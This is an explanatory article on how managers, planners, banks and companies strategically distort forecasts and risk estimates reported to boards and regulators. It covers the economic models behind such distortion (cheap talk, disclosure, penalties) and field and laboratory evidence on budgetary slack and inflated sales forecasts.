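# Strategic distortion of forecasts and risk estimates reported to boards and regulators

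## What is a distorted forecast, and how does it differ from an honest mistake?

Boards, regulators and investors act on forecasts and risk estimates that other people produce. A sales manager tells headquarters what next year's revenue will be, and a bank tells its supervisor how much it could lose in a day's trading. A city tells the national government what a tunnel will cost. AI developers now publish estimates of what their models can do and how dangerous they are. The people who supply these figures usually know more about them than the recipients do, and often gain when the recipients believe a figure that is too high or too low.

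Strategic distortion means reporting a figure that differs from your real estimate because you gain from the difference. The reported figure can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A project promoter wants the expected cost to look low, while a manager whose bonus depends on beating a target wants an easy target, so he submits an easier forecast than the one he believes. Accountants call the manager's practice budgetary slack.

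Forecasts also go wrong when everyone is honest, and that makes distortion hard to study.

### Splitting the error

Three quantities are enough to state the problem. Let *r* be the figure that someone reports, *m* the private estimate (what the reporter believes at the time) and *x* what later happens. Then

*x* − *r* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *r*)

The first bracket is honest error, the gap between belief and outcome. The second, the gap between *m* and *r*, is distortion if the reporter gains from it. A typing mistake also creates a gap between *m* and *r*, but it isn't strategic.

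Suppose a planner privately expects a bridge to cost $130 million. She tells the city council $100 million, because the council would reject anything dearer, and the bridge ends up costing $150 million. Of the $50 million overrun, $30 million is distortion and $20 million is honest error. The council, however, sees only the 100 and the 150, and other planners could have left it with the same two numbers, or with better ones:

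| Planner (figures in $ million) | Report *r* | Private estimate *m* | Outcome *x* | Honest error *x* − *m* | Distortion *m* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades the figure, then has some bad luck | 100 | 130 | 150 | 20 | 30 |
| Believes her own report | 100 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Shades heavily, then has some good luck | 100 | 160 | 150 | −10 | 60 |
| Shades the figure, then good luck covers it | 100 | 130 | 100 | −30 | 30 |

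The last planner looks like a perfect forecaster. A large miss does not prove distortion, and an accurate result does not rule it out.

Very occasionally somebody discloses the private estimate, *m*. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that the Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, the private estimate was about 56 million, and the overrun of 95 million consists of roughly 49 million of distortion and 46 million of honest error. This split depends on the son's word, and the family had a reason to blame the politicians because his father had taken the blame for the overrun. Yet even though his account attributes most of the percentage overrun to "politics", it implies that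 nearly half of the overrun in dollars was honest error.

Honest error itself has two ingredients. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors sort the causes of bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck, and both delusion and bad luck belong inside *x* − *m*. Delusion here is mostly optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect better results than occur. To separate it from luck, add a fourth quantity, *b*, for the best forecast that anyone could have made with the information available at the time:

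*x* − *r* = (*x* − *b*) + (*b* − *m*) + (*m* − *r*)

If the best available forecast for the bridge was $140 million, then $10 million of the first planner's $50 million overrun came from bad luck, $10 million from optimism and $30 million from distortion.

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025), a study of sales forecasts by American businesses, uses a similar model that divides forecast error into a predictable part and an unpredictable shock. (It subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so its signs are the reverse of those here.) The shocks average out over many forecasts, leaving the predictable part. But that part is *b* − *r*, the sum of optimism bias and distortion, and we cannot separate the two using past forecasts and outcomes alone.

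To help tell distortion from honest error, Flyvbjerg and colleagues ask whether the forecaster's incentives match the reader's, and whether the forecaster gets frequent, clear feedback to learn from. Weather forecasters have both matching incentives and such feedback, and their errors show little bias. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company have little reason to lie about its prospects but few chances to learn, so their errors probably come from delusion. Computer game makers release titles often enough to learn, yet keep announcing release dates they miss, partly to keep customers from buying a rival's product. Forecasters for a one-off concert hall have neither matching incentives nor frequent feedback. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that deliberate distortion takes over from optimism as projects grow and attract top management's attention, though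 researchers still dispute how much of the overrun on large projects it explains.

### Distorting without a false number

The bridge planner states a figure she does not believe. A careful reporter can produce the same distortion using only figures they believe. Bank risk reports contain several examples of how, because regulators have written rules against some of these methods.

The central figure in those reports is value at risk, the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1 in 100. A day when the loss exceeds the reported value at risk is called an exception. A backtest compares past forecasts or risk estimates with what then happened, which for a bank means counting exceptions. If a 1-in-100 figure is accurate, the bank should have two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

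Choosing the method is perhaps the easiest way to change such a figure. A bank that estimates its risk from a calm period in the market gets a lower figure than one whose data include a crash, and both banks can defend their calculations. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, limits this choice for individual trading desks. It requires the most recent 12 months of data, equally weighted, and forbids rescaling that would shorten the period.

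Timing can also make a report misleading. A bank can cut its positions just before the reporting date and rebuild them afterwards, so that an accurate report for that day misrepresents the rest of the quarter. The Basel Committee calls this window-dressing in *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, its wider standard on capital against trading losses, and expects supervisors to prevent it. Company managers face a similar temptation with earnings guidance, the company's public forecast of its sales or profit. If they have already lowered their private estimate, they can hold back the new guidance until after a share sale.

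Vague wording is harder to police. A reporter who believes there is a 12% chance of failure can write that the risk is "low". Some readers will take that to mean 1%, and no later event will prove the word wrong.

Someone who must act once a risk passes a set level can also redefine that level, or what counts towards it. This can be legitimate when the reporter does it openly. The Basel rules let a bank disregard an exception that stems from a risk factor its model cannot capture, but only if separate capital covers the loss, the bank has notified its supervisor, and the supervisor does not object.

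Finally, a reporter can leave results out: run five tests and publish four.

The decomposition covers all of these if *r* is the figure a reasonable reader would take from the report, whether or not the report states it. This makes *r* less exact, but a definition limited to stated figures would exclude anyone who misleads readers without writing down a false number.

### How large honest error can be

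Inferring distortion from a bad forecast requires knowing how inaccurate forecasts are when the forecaster is trying to be right. Public forecasts are poor evidence of this because companies may slant them to influence investors. Bloom and colleagues therefore paid for accurate forecasts. They worked with a large American payments company to survey 6,594 of the businesses that used it, in ten waves between 2019 and 2024. Respondents, nearly all founders or chief executives, forecast the revenue that would pass through the payments company over the next three months, and the researchers checked each forecast against the transaction records. A forecast within 10% of the actual figure won a reward, normally $25 but as much as $400 in some waves, and respondents had little to gain by misleading the researchers.

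Only 18% of the 18,060 forecasts came within 10% of actual sales. Without any of the study's interventions, the share was 17.4%, and owners would have done about two percentage points better by repeating last quarter's sales. Forecasts were on average 16% too high, measured against the midpoint of forecast and outcome. Owners also misjudged their uncertainty. When they gave the lowest and highest sales they thought plausible, 39% of outcomes fell outside that range, and in one wave they put their chance of winning the reward at 63%.

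Most of the error doesn't show up in the average. Among firms that forecast eight times or more, the firm at the 10th percentile habitually forecast 37% too low, and the firm at the 90th percentile 51% too high. Optimism shared by all firms accounted for only about 3% of the mean squared error. A single forecast that misses in the flattering direction is therefore weak evidence of anything.

A run of misses in the same direction is better evidence of distortion, but less conclusive than it seems. In this sample, about a quarter of one forecast's error carried over into the next, and some of it remained more than two years later. Bloom and colleagues note that Ma and colleagues (2024) found a relationship of similar size in larger firms, using managers' forecasts from a Bank of Italy survey. Managers apparently keep making similar mistakes after seeing the results, even when nobody pays them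 to mislead.

The American researchers also ran four randomised trials to find out why the forecasts were so poor. In one, they asked owners to look up their recent revenue on the payments company's dashboard before forecasting. This raised the share of winning forecasts by two percentage points, but the gain had disappeared by the next wave. Practising on up to ten made-up businesses roughly halved errors in the exercise but did not improve owners' forecasts of their own sales. Thinking through best and worst cases beforehand had no effect either.

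The remaining trial randomly varied the reward from nothing to $400. Among owners offered the highest reward, average optimism fell by about three quarters. Accuracy improved only slightly, because most of the error did not come from shared optimism. Each extra $100 added 0.9 percentage points to the share of winning forecasts.

These are mostly tiny businesses, with a median of two employees, and only 10–15% of the firms contacted replied in a typical wave. Large companies often employ professional forecasters, and earlier studies of them found more moderate errors. The 18% is therefore not a benchmark for a bank or an AI developer. But sincere people with money at stake can probably be badly and persistently wrong in those organizations too, so the burden of proof is on whoever alleges distortion.

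### Hard cases

A planner may honestly report a figure well above the cost she expects, because running out of money halfway through building a road would be very costly. British transport guidance, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe it, allows for this. A funder who will accept a 50% risk of overrun adds 15% to the estimated cost of a road, and one who will accept only a 20% risk adds 32%. A road with a base estimate of £100 million can therefore have a budget of £115 million or £132 million, and the same planner can honestly report both if she labels each with its risk of overrun. If she presents the £132 million as the middle estimate in order to have money to spare, she has distorted it by £17 million. Value at risk is also an openly labelled high percentile, so a bank that loses less than its value at risk on 99 days in 100 has not exaggerated its risk. Comparing *m* with *r* therefore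 makes sense only if both refer to the same point in the range of outcomes.

A manager who sincerely believes what suits him is a harder case. His *m* equals his *r*, so on the definition above his distortion is zero and the whole miss is honest error. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) also separates optimism bias from deliberate misrepresentation, but it calls both deception, with optimism bias as self-deception. This view has some merit. Economists write of motivated reasoning, in which people hold a rosy belief because it helps them to persuade employees, investors or themselves, and Bloom and colleagues offer it as one explanation of their reward trial. If $400 is enough to bring a forecast down, perhaps the owner partly knew that the usual figure was too high. But owners who could win $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the forecast, against 50 seconds for those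 who could win nothing, so they may simply have thought harder and changed their minds, and the trial cannot distinguish this explanation from motivated reasoning.

The definition should still depend on what the person believed, because distortion and honest error need different remedies. A penalty for lying does little to someone who thinks he is telling the truth, whereas past results from similar cases might correct him. But this definition leaves a loophole for organisations, because private estimates belong to individuals. A company can put its most hopeful executive in charge of the report while the engineers who expect worse stay silent. One British planner told Flyvbjerg and a consultancy that planners often know the real costs but find it difficult to tell the politicians. The person who signs the final figure may then be sincere, because the distortion happened earlier, when someone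 passed on a number lower than their own estimate, or none at all. The comparison of *m* with *r* therefore has to be made at each step in the reporting chain.

A report can also distort by leaving out the worst test, even if every sentence in it is true. A company might test four ways of breaking through a product's safeguards, find that three succeed in 2% of attempts and the fourth in 40%, and publish only the three. Readers would conclude that attackers get through about 2% of the time, while the company knows of a method that works twenty times as often and gains from their ignorance. If the question is how well the best known attack performs, the report distorts the answer by 38 percentage points. The omission would not be distortion if the engineers dropped the fourth test because the equipment was faulty and truly gave its result no weight, since readers would then be left with the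 same estimate the engineers hold. An outsider cannot tell from the published report which of these happened. The Basel Committee deals with the same difficulty in backtests by disregarding motive, so a day for which a bank cannot produce its profit figure or its value at risk counts as an exception.

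## Why do biased reports survive when readers expect the bias?

Reporters often distort forecasts even when readers expect the bias and could correct for it. A city council that knows planners understate costs could add 30% to every estimate, and investors who expect managers to exaggerate could lower every forecast. If readers did this well, reporters would gain nothing from distortion. Economists have studied why it survives since the early 1980s, and the answer depends mostly on how difficult or damaging it is for someone to make a false report. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a telephone message, which is easy to leave and can contain anything, with a doctor's framed degree, which we can reasonably assume nobody forged. Forecasts are more like the telephone message, while test results and audited accounts are more like the degree.

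### When a false report costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if its content doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender is better informed than the receiver and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose the head of a division knows how much money a project merits, and headquarters knows only that the amount is between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Headquarters wants to grant exactly what the project merits, while the head wants $5 million more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants.

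Headquarters can't correct for the bias by subtracting $5 million. The head would then add $10 million, since a larger number is no harder for her to write. If headquarters subtracted $10 million, she would add $15 million. Any deduction would lead her to pad more, so headquarters cannot rely on exact figures.

It can rely on broad categories. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives the rule that fixes their boundaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the head's bias is *b* = 0.05, and the most informative arrangement has three messages:

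| What the project merits ($ million) | What the head says | What headquarters grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | "Small" | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | "Medium" | 30.0 |
| 46.7 to 100 | "Large" | 73.3 |

Headquarters grants the midpoint of each range. If a project merits exactly $13.3 million, the head would like $18.3 million for it. Reporting "small" gets her $11.7 million less than she would like and "medium" gets her $11.7 million more, so she is indifferent between them. She prefers "small" if the project merits slightly less and "medium" if it merits slightly more. She therefore has no reason to lie about the category, even though she would lie about the exact figure.

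The same indifference has to hold at every boundary. Writing θₙ for the *n*th boundary, the condition simplifies to

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

so each category is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. If the first boundary is at *a*, the next two are at 2*a* + 0.2 and 3*a* + 0.6. With three messages the last of these must equal 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.133, 0.467 and 1. Four messages would require 4*a* + 1.2 = 1, and *a* would be negative, so three is the maximum. The lowest category is the narrowest because a modest request goes against the head's interest, and headquarters can therefore take it more literally.

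Without the three messages, headquarters would grant $50 million every time, with a root-mean-square error of $28.9 million. The messages reduce that error to $12.6 million. The head loses from the arrangement too. Her grants miss what she wants by $13.6 million on the same measure, whereas they would always fall short by $5 million if she could bind herself to tell the exact truth. She can't, because once headquarters believed her, she would gain by padding her reports.

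As the bias *b* grows, the number of categories falls. Three messages are possible only while the bias is below $8.3 million, and two only while it is below $25 million. At a bias of $20 million, the head can credibly say only whether the project merits more or less than $10 million. At $25 million or more, headquarters learns nothing from her report and ignores it.

Even when the bias is small, headquarters and the head can always end up in a situation where messages are ignored. If headquarters ignores every message, the head has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, headquarters is right to ignore them. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) argue that, under certain conditions, people who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour end up with informative messages instead. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments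 in which senders conveyed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as the theory predicts. But their messages were more informative than predicted, so some people apparently tell the truth even when they would gain from lying.

Some reporters want the same decision whatever the facts. If a promoter always wants approval, the funder can't rely on what he says about a single project's merits, because he would say the same about a bad project. He may still be credible about which of two projects is better. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't mind which good he sells, so he can honestly name the better one, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Wolitzky is unsure how robust this result is, since even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods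 might determine what the seller says.

### When reporters can stay silent but cannot forge

The results change if reporters can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) began this line of work. In Milgrom's example, buyers assume that any information a salesman holds back is unfavourable to his product.

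Suppose every manufacturer has tested its product and has a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If they took silence to mean an average score of 50, every manufacturer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish, and then those above 12.5. This continues until only a manufacturer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers learn every score, even if no law requires disclosure.

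This theory applies to more than product tests. Managers get private information from reading and drafting budgets, as Dye (1986) points out in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, and an auditor can inspect a budget. Yet managers often withhold their forecasts. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why they do so even when publication would not affect the firm's future earnings, which rules out keeping secrets from competitors as the reason.

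His explanation is that readers may not know whether the manager has any evidence. Suppose a quarter of the manufacturers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Buyers can then no longer assume the worst when a manufacturer stays silent. With the same scores as before, manufacturers above 33.3 publish and those below keep quiet. The silent group contains equal numbers of untested manufacturers, whose products average 50, and tested manufacturers with poor results, whose products average 16.7. Buyers correctly value the group at 33.3, but this overvalues a manufacturer with a score of 10 and, on average, undervalues those that never ran the test.

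Withholding a bad result can benefit a company even when readers have only a little doubt that the result exists. If only one manufacturer in a hundred lacks a result, those with scores below about 9 still do better by withholding them. The company in the earlier example that ran four attacks on its product and published three relies on the same uncertainty, because its readers don't know that a fourth result exists. If they knew, they could treat the missing result as bad news.

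Unravelling also depends on readers knowing what the reporter wants them to believe. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (1997) states the usual condition that the sender must always gain, or always lose, when the receiver chooses a higher action. A company that wants investors to think its product is powerful and a regulator to think it is harmless may not meet this condition. If it publishes nothing about the product's power, investors may suspect weakness while the regulator suspects danger, and at least one of them will be wrong.

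### When inflation fools nobody

Managers may exaggerate even when investors correct for it perfectly. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who give up good investments to raise current earnings, hoping to mislead the stock market about their firms' value. They do this even though the market expects it and adjusts for it, so nobody is misled.

In a hypothetical example, a company has earned $100 million. Its manager can report more by cutting spending that would have paid off later. Adding *z* million this way costs the company *z*²/20 million in future profit, so each extra million costs more than the last. The manager values a $1 million increase in investors' estimate of earnings as much as $1 million of future profit. His best choice is to add $10 million, because each million beyond that would cost the company more than $1 million. He reports $110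 million, and investors, who can do the same calculation, subtract $10 million and correctly estimate earnings at $100 million.

If the manager reported an honest $100 million, investors would still subtract $10 million and conclude that the company had earned only $90 million. Inflating the figure raises their estimate by $10 million and costs $5 million, so he does it. He would be better off if investors expected an honest report and he gave one, but he can't change their expectations alone, and if they did trust him, he would gain by cheating. Investors arrive at the true figure, so this isn't distortion as defined earlier, but the company still loses $5 million.

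The padding settles at $10 million because it carries a penalty, whereas the division head's padding carried none and so never settled. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats penalized lying as a case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Most real forecasts probably belong there, since a manager who misses his own forecast usually suffers some embarrassment or loss of trust. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models a sender who can use both messages that carry no penalty and messages that are penalized if false. He shows that as the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

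Investors in this example can undo the padding because they know exactly what the manager gains and loses by it. Readers rarely know that much. Suppose half of all managers add $20 million, half add nothing, and investors cannot tell them apart. The best investors can do is subtract $10 million from every manager's figure. They overestimate the exaggerators by $10 million and underestimate the honest managers by the same amount. Their average error is zero, but the exaggerators gain and the honest managers lose. No uniform discount can correct this, which may be the most common reason why managers can still gain from distortion that everyone expects.

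### When a later penalty is worth risking

Readers who can't correct a report may be able to punish it afterwards. The usual starting point is Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and reprinted in 1974, which treats an offence as a gamble that people take when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Applied to reporting, and leaving aside attitudes to risk, this means that someone misreports when

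*G* > *pF*

where *G* is the gain now, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the later penalty. If a false figure brings in $10 million, the chance of detection is 20% and the penalty is $60 million, the expected penalty is $12 million and honesty pays.

But an inspector who finds a bad forecast also has to show that the reporter didn't believe it. This lowers *p*, and vague wording can lower it almost to zero. A regulator could instead punish every large miss so that no liar escapes by claiming an honest mistake, but that would also penalize honest people who were wrong. If an honest reporter has a probability *q* of receiving the same penalty, honesty saves only (*p* − *q*)*F*. With *q* at 8%, the saving in the example falls from $12 million to $7.2 million, and misreporting becomes profitable again. The penalty would have to exceed $83 million to deter it.

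Delay weakens the penalty further. In the earlier case where honest reporters face no penalty, suppose the $60 million falls due three years after the report. A company that can borrow at 5% a year values the expected $12 million at $10.4 million today, and reports honestly. A company so short of cash that it would pay 30% a year values it at $5.5 million, and misreports. Any chance that the company fails first reduces the threat again, and a company with only $20 million can't lose more than that, however large the fine. A manager who expects to change jobs within two years may ignore the penalty unless it would still apply to him after he leaves. The company short of cash probably also has the larger *G*, because a good forecast may persuade someone to keep it alive, so penalties deter least the companies most tempted to misreport. Banks face an unusually explicit version of this trade-off,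 since reporting a low value at risk saves capital now but a run of exceptions raises the capital requirement later.

In theory, a regulator can make up for rare inspections with heavier fines, but only if companies can pay them. A 2% chance of losing $600 million has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of losing $60 million only for a company that has $600 million. For companies with less, the regulator has to detect more of the misreporting, or detect it sooner.

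Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the possibility of confession. Suppose the regulator offers a fixed fine of just under $12 million to anyone who admits a false report before an inspector finds it. Someone who expects to lose $12 million on average will accept, and misreporting remains almost as expensive as before. The two advantages Kaplow and Shavell identify are that the regulator saves the effort of detecting people who confess, and that those people face a certain fine instead of a gamble. But the offer works only if the threat of detection is credible, and it has the same problem with delay, because the company that values the later penalty at $5.5 million won't pay almost $12 million today to avoid it.

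### Why some reports are too high and others too low

In all these models, the direction of the bias depends on what the reader will do with the figure. A sales manager building budgetary slack wants headquarters to expect low sales, but if she needs money for a new product, she wants it to expect high sales. She may send a low forecast to one committee and a high one to another in the same month, even though her private estimate is the same. A chief executive about to sell shares gains from a high profit forecast, but after the sale may prefer one the company can easily beat. People reporting risk usually gain from a low estimate because it avoids costly safeguards, but a department that wants a bigger safety budget gains from a high one.

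A reader who knows only that forecasts are biased doesn't know whether to adjust them up or down. They need to find out which decisions depend on the number, and which of those decisions the reporter cares about most.

Some forecasters care only about looking skilled, not about whether the figure is high or low. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers this motive in a single framework, along with competition between forecasters and ordinary bias. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's sales is 100. An analyst's own research points to 120, and she gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 110. Clients who expect honesty will work backwards from 110 to the 120 in her research, and later judge her by how close that 120 came to actual sales. But she expects sales of 110, so she would like clients to think her research pointed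 to 110. To give that impression she reports 105, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast, even though nobody pays her to be optimistic or pessimistic.

The shading stops working once clients expect it, for the same reason that the division head's padding stopped working. The forecasts then have no systematic lean towards the consensus, but they are less precise than the analyst's real opinion.

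A prize for the single best forecast has the opposite effect, making forecasts more spread out than the analysts' beliefs. If ten analysts all forecast 110, they share the prize. If one of them forecasts 115 instead, she wins it alone whenever sales exceed 112.5. A proper scoring rule, which pays each forecaster most on average for reporting what she believes, avoids this problem as long as her pay doesn't depend on her rank.

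Neither kind of shading necessarily makes forecasts too high or too low on average. The analyst who lowers her forecast from 110 to 105 when her research is encouraging raises it from 90 to 95 when her research is discouraging. Over many forecasts these errors cancel out, so the shading does not show up in her average error.

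## Do managers distort the figures they pass up to headquarters and the board?

Few chief executives make their own forecasts. A product manager or an engineer supplies a figure, and several layers of management may revise it before the board sees it. Unlike outside investors, researchers are sometimes allowed to read a company's bonus rules and interview the people who produced the numbers. But they can almost never see what those people privately expected, so most of their evidence on intent is indirect.

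### Sales forecasts that run high

*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) studied a large Western European drug company in 2009 and 2010. The company's product managers forecast the monthly sales of their own products three months ahead, and its factories used those forecasts to plan production. For four example products over 48 months, the forecasts were on average 16.2% too high.

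The product managers had a reason to forecast high. A high forecast led to more stock, more stock meant fewer missed sales, and revenue and market share determined 38% of their annual bonus. Forecast accuracy did not affect the bonus. Unsold stock was a problem for the demand managers, who turned the forecasts into orders and had bonus targets for stock and service levels. They could challenge a forecast at a monthly meeting, but the product manager made the final decision. The sums were modest, however. The whole bonus came to 12% of a product manager's annual salary, so revenue and market share together were worth less than 5% of it.

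An overshoot of 16% does not prove distortion. Bloom and colleagues paid business owners for accurate forecasts, and those owners overshot by about as much (on a slightly different measure). Scheele also picked the four products to illustrate the problem, and the figures for the whole company are milder. There, 58% of forecasts exceeded sales, against the 50% that Scheele takes as unbiased, and the excess was statistically significant in nearly half of the sales units. Honest forecasting may explain some of that excess, because if a product sells steadily with an occasional large peak, an honest forecast of its average sales will be too high in most months.

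The managers' colleagues gave Scheele better evidence of intent. One demand manager said that product managers "always plan with buffers in their forecasts", because the only consequence they noticed was running out of stock. In an internal survey, half of the demand managers were dissatisfied with the accuracy of the forecasts. Of these, 70% blamed poor motivation and the wrong incentives, and 30% blamed a lack of skill. But the demand managers weren't neutral witnesses, because they had to deal with the results of bad forecasts and some thought they could do the job better themselves.

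The interviews also suggest that some managers simply neglected their forecasts. A product manager in South America who was running a huge marketing campaign wanted to push sales even if that made the forecast less accurate. Product managers often left such campaigns out of their forecasts, which makes a forecast too low. Inflated forecasts became less common after the company tied a small part of product managers' bonuses to accuracy, so lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation. The managers may have stopped padding their forecasts or just taken more care.

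The product managers' forecasts were still useful because they rose and fell with demand, even though in theory the factory should learn nothing from the forecast of someone who always wants more stock. The factory's planners were not allowed to alter a forecast, but one head of supply management explained that they adjusted the order quantities when they mistrusted it.

Laboratory experiments can show distortion directly because the experimenter gives each subject the private estimate. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) tested a similar conflict between two firms, in which a manufacturer who knew more about demand sent a forecast to a supplier deciding how much capacity to build. The manufacturer wanted plenty of supply and faced no penalty for inflating the forecast, so in theory the forecasts should have carried no information. They were considerably more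 truthful than that, which the paper attributes to people's wish to trust others and to be trustworthy. Trust varied with the cost of capacity, the uncertainty of demand and the subjects' cultural background. Scheele ran similar experiments with a sales department and an operations department in place of the two firms. The sales side was again more honest than self-interest predicts, and the operations side expected this.

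This kind of honesty reduces the padding but does not eliminate it. Scheele cites field research from the semiconductor industry in which buyers used their better knowledge of the market to manipulate their suppliers' production. At the drug company, people who worked together every month still produced forecasts that were biased towards the product managers' interests.

### Budgets that run low

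The same sales manager has the opposite incentive when headquarters turns her forecast into a target. She can build budgetary slack by understating revenue or overstating costs. A good year can also raise her later targets. Leone, Misra and Zimmerman (2006) found that sales quotas at one Fortune 500 company rose after good results more readily than they fell after bad ones. A manager who expects this has a reason to hide good news, and perhaps to hold back some sales.

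Surveys show that managers and accountants worry about slack, but accounting researchers can't measure it from a survey unless they know what the manager really expected. They have therefore used experiments, many of them based on a simple model by Antle and Eppen (1985). Suppose a manager and his superior both know that a project will bring in $100,000, but only the manager knows that it will cost $60,000. He submits a cost budget, and if the superior accepts it, he keeps whatever he doesn't spend. A budget of $90,000 gives him $30,000 and leaves the company with $10,000. A manager who cared only about money would submit the highest budget the superior might accept, whatever the true cost.

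Most subjects in budgeting experiments overstate costs by less than they could, according to studies since 1985 that Douthit and Stevens (2015) review in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*. This may reflect generosity instead of honesty, since a subject who claims less also leaves more money for the superior. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) separated the two motives by having some subjects state the project's cost as a fact and others only propose how to divide the profit. Both groups could claim the same sums, but only the first had to lie to claim more. The first group claimed less than the second when subjects had the final say on the budget. When the superior could reject the proposal, the difference disappeared, apparently because subjects now saw the budget as a negotiation.

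That would be bad news for real companies, where superiors can nearly always reject a budget. Douthit and Stevens suspected that fairness had distracted the subjects, because they could see how much the superior would earn. They repeated the experiment with the superior's pay hidden, as it usually is at work, and once again slack fell strongly when managers had to state a fact. With the pay visible, the effect was weaker and only marginally significant. In a second experiment the superior also set the manager's salary. Managers were somewhat more honest when they got a higher salary, but the reduction in slack did not cover the extra pay. Superiors were also more likely to reject a given budget if it contained a claim about cost, even though rejecting it lost them money.

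A company can probably get a more honest figure by asking managers what something will cost than by asking them to bid for a budget. But these experiments lasted a single round, and no superior found out the true cost. Real managers deal with the same superior every year and see what happens to colleagues who were frank. Michael Jensen, an economist who has called such budgeting a game that encourages lying, thinks the incentives to lie prevail.

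### How far the bias travels

If headquarters corrected for slack, its own expectations would be accurate and the slack would do limited harm. Fritsch, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2025) tested whether it does in *Budgeting biases and profit expectations*, using confidential data on companies' internal profit forecasts from 2013 to 2019. They compared senior managers' profit expectations with how each company used its budgets. Companies that relied one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary) more on budgets to judge performance had profit forecasts biased downward by 14–27%. There was some evidence of an upward bias when budgets mattered more for dividing up resources.

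Both effects are in the directions that would be expected if managers were acting in their own interest. The downward bias was also stronger where slack is easier to hide, for instance when more of the budget was newly planned, when the figures were more aggregated, and when the company relied more on information from below. Sincere caution could also produce some of this, because a manager who will be judged against a number may think harder about what could go wrong and lower his forecast. These are also correlations, so companies that rely heavily on budgets may differ from others in ways that also affect their forecasts.

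Interviews with finance chiefs suggest that the bias survives because senior managers partly tolerate inaccurate forecasts. They do so because their subordinates know more than they do, past errors are hard to learn from, and challenging people damages working relationships. A finance chief who passes a low forecast to the board may therefore suspect that it is padded.

Middle managers also have their own targets, which can affect what they tell headquarters about their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, studied 7,492 sales managers and their 61,092 immediate subordinates at 244 companies that used the same online service to calculate sales pay. A sales manager's quota depends on the team's combined sales. Companies let the manager lower a salesperson's quota, typically for reasons outside that person's control, because managers can tell bad luck from bad work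 better than headquarters can. But a manager can also use this discretion for his own benefit. A weak salesperson with a reachable quota may bring forward the few sales the manager needs to meet his own, even if the company would be better off replacing that person.

Benson compared salespeople whose results would decide whether their manager made his quota with salespeople whose results would not. He estimates that the managers' own quotas explain 13–15% of the quota adjustments for poor performers and of the decisions to keep them. This is unusually good evidence of motive, because whether one person's sales are decisive depends largely on how much the rest of the team has sold. But the study concerns decisions about staff rather than reported figures. A lowered quota only implies the false claim that the salesperson was unlucky, and most of the adjustments have some other explanation.

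Benson also found that teams beat the manager's quota by 5% or less nearly four times as often as they finished just below it. Extra effort near the quota would produce some of this pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to establish that anyone misreported. Murphy (2000), whom Benson cites, found that bonuses are steadier and earnings smoother at companies that base managers' targets on internal standards, such as budgets, than at companies that use outside standards, which managers cannot influence.

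Slack in internal budgets can also affect the forecasts a company publishes. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of Japanese listed companies that combined a postal survey with the companies' published earnings forecasts and later results. The survey measured lower-level managers' participation in setting budgets on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point raised the chance that top managers would publish a pessimistic forecast by 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points. If the effect is the same across the scale, a company scoring 7 would be 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to publish one than a company scoring 1. The effect was stronger where lower-level managers' pay depended closely on performance, as one would expect if slack were the cause.

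The researchers inferred the slack from the link between participation and pessimism and did not observe it directly. Companies that consult their junior managers may also be more cautious in public, which could also explain the link. If the researchers' explanation is right, a chief executive can publish a distorted forecast in good faith, and an investor who suspects her of managing expectations would be overlooking the motives of managers below her.

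### Bad news on its way up

Risk estimates pass through the same layers of management as sales figures, but people also have personal reasons to understate the risk. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2007) found that bank loan officers kept bad news about borrowers from their supervisors because it would have shown that the officers had misjudged those borrowers. An engineer who reports a fault in her own design also reveals her own mistake.

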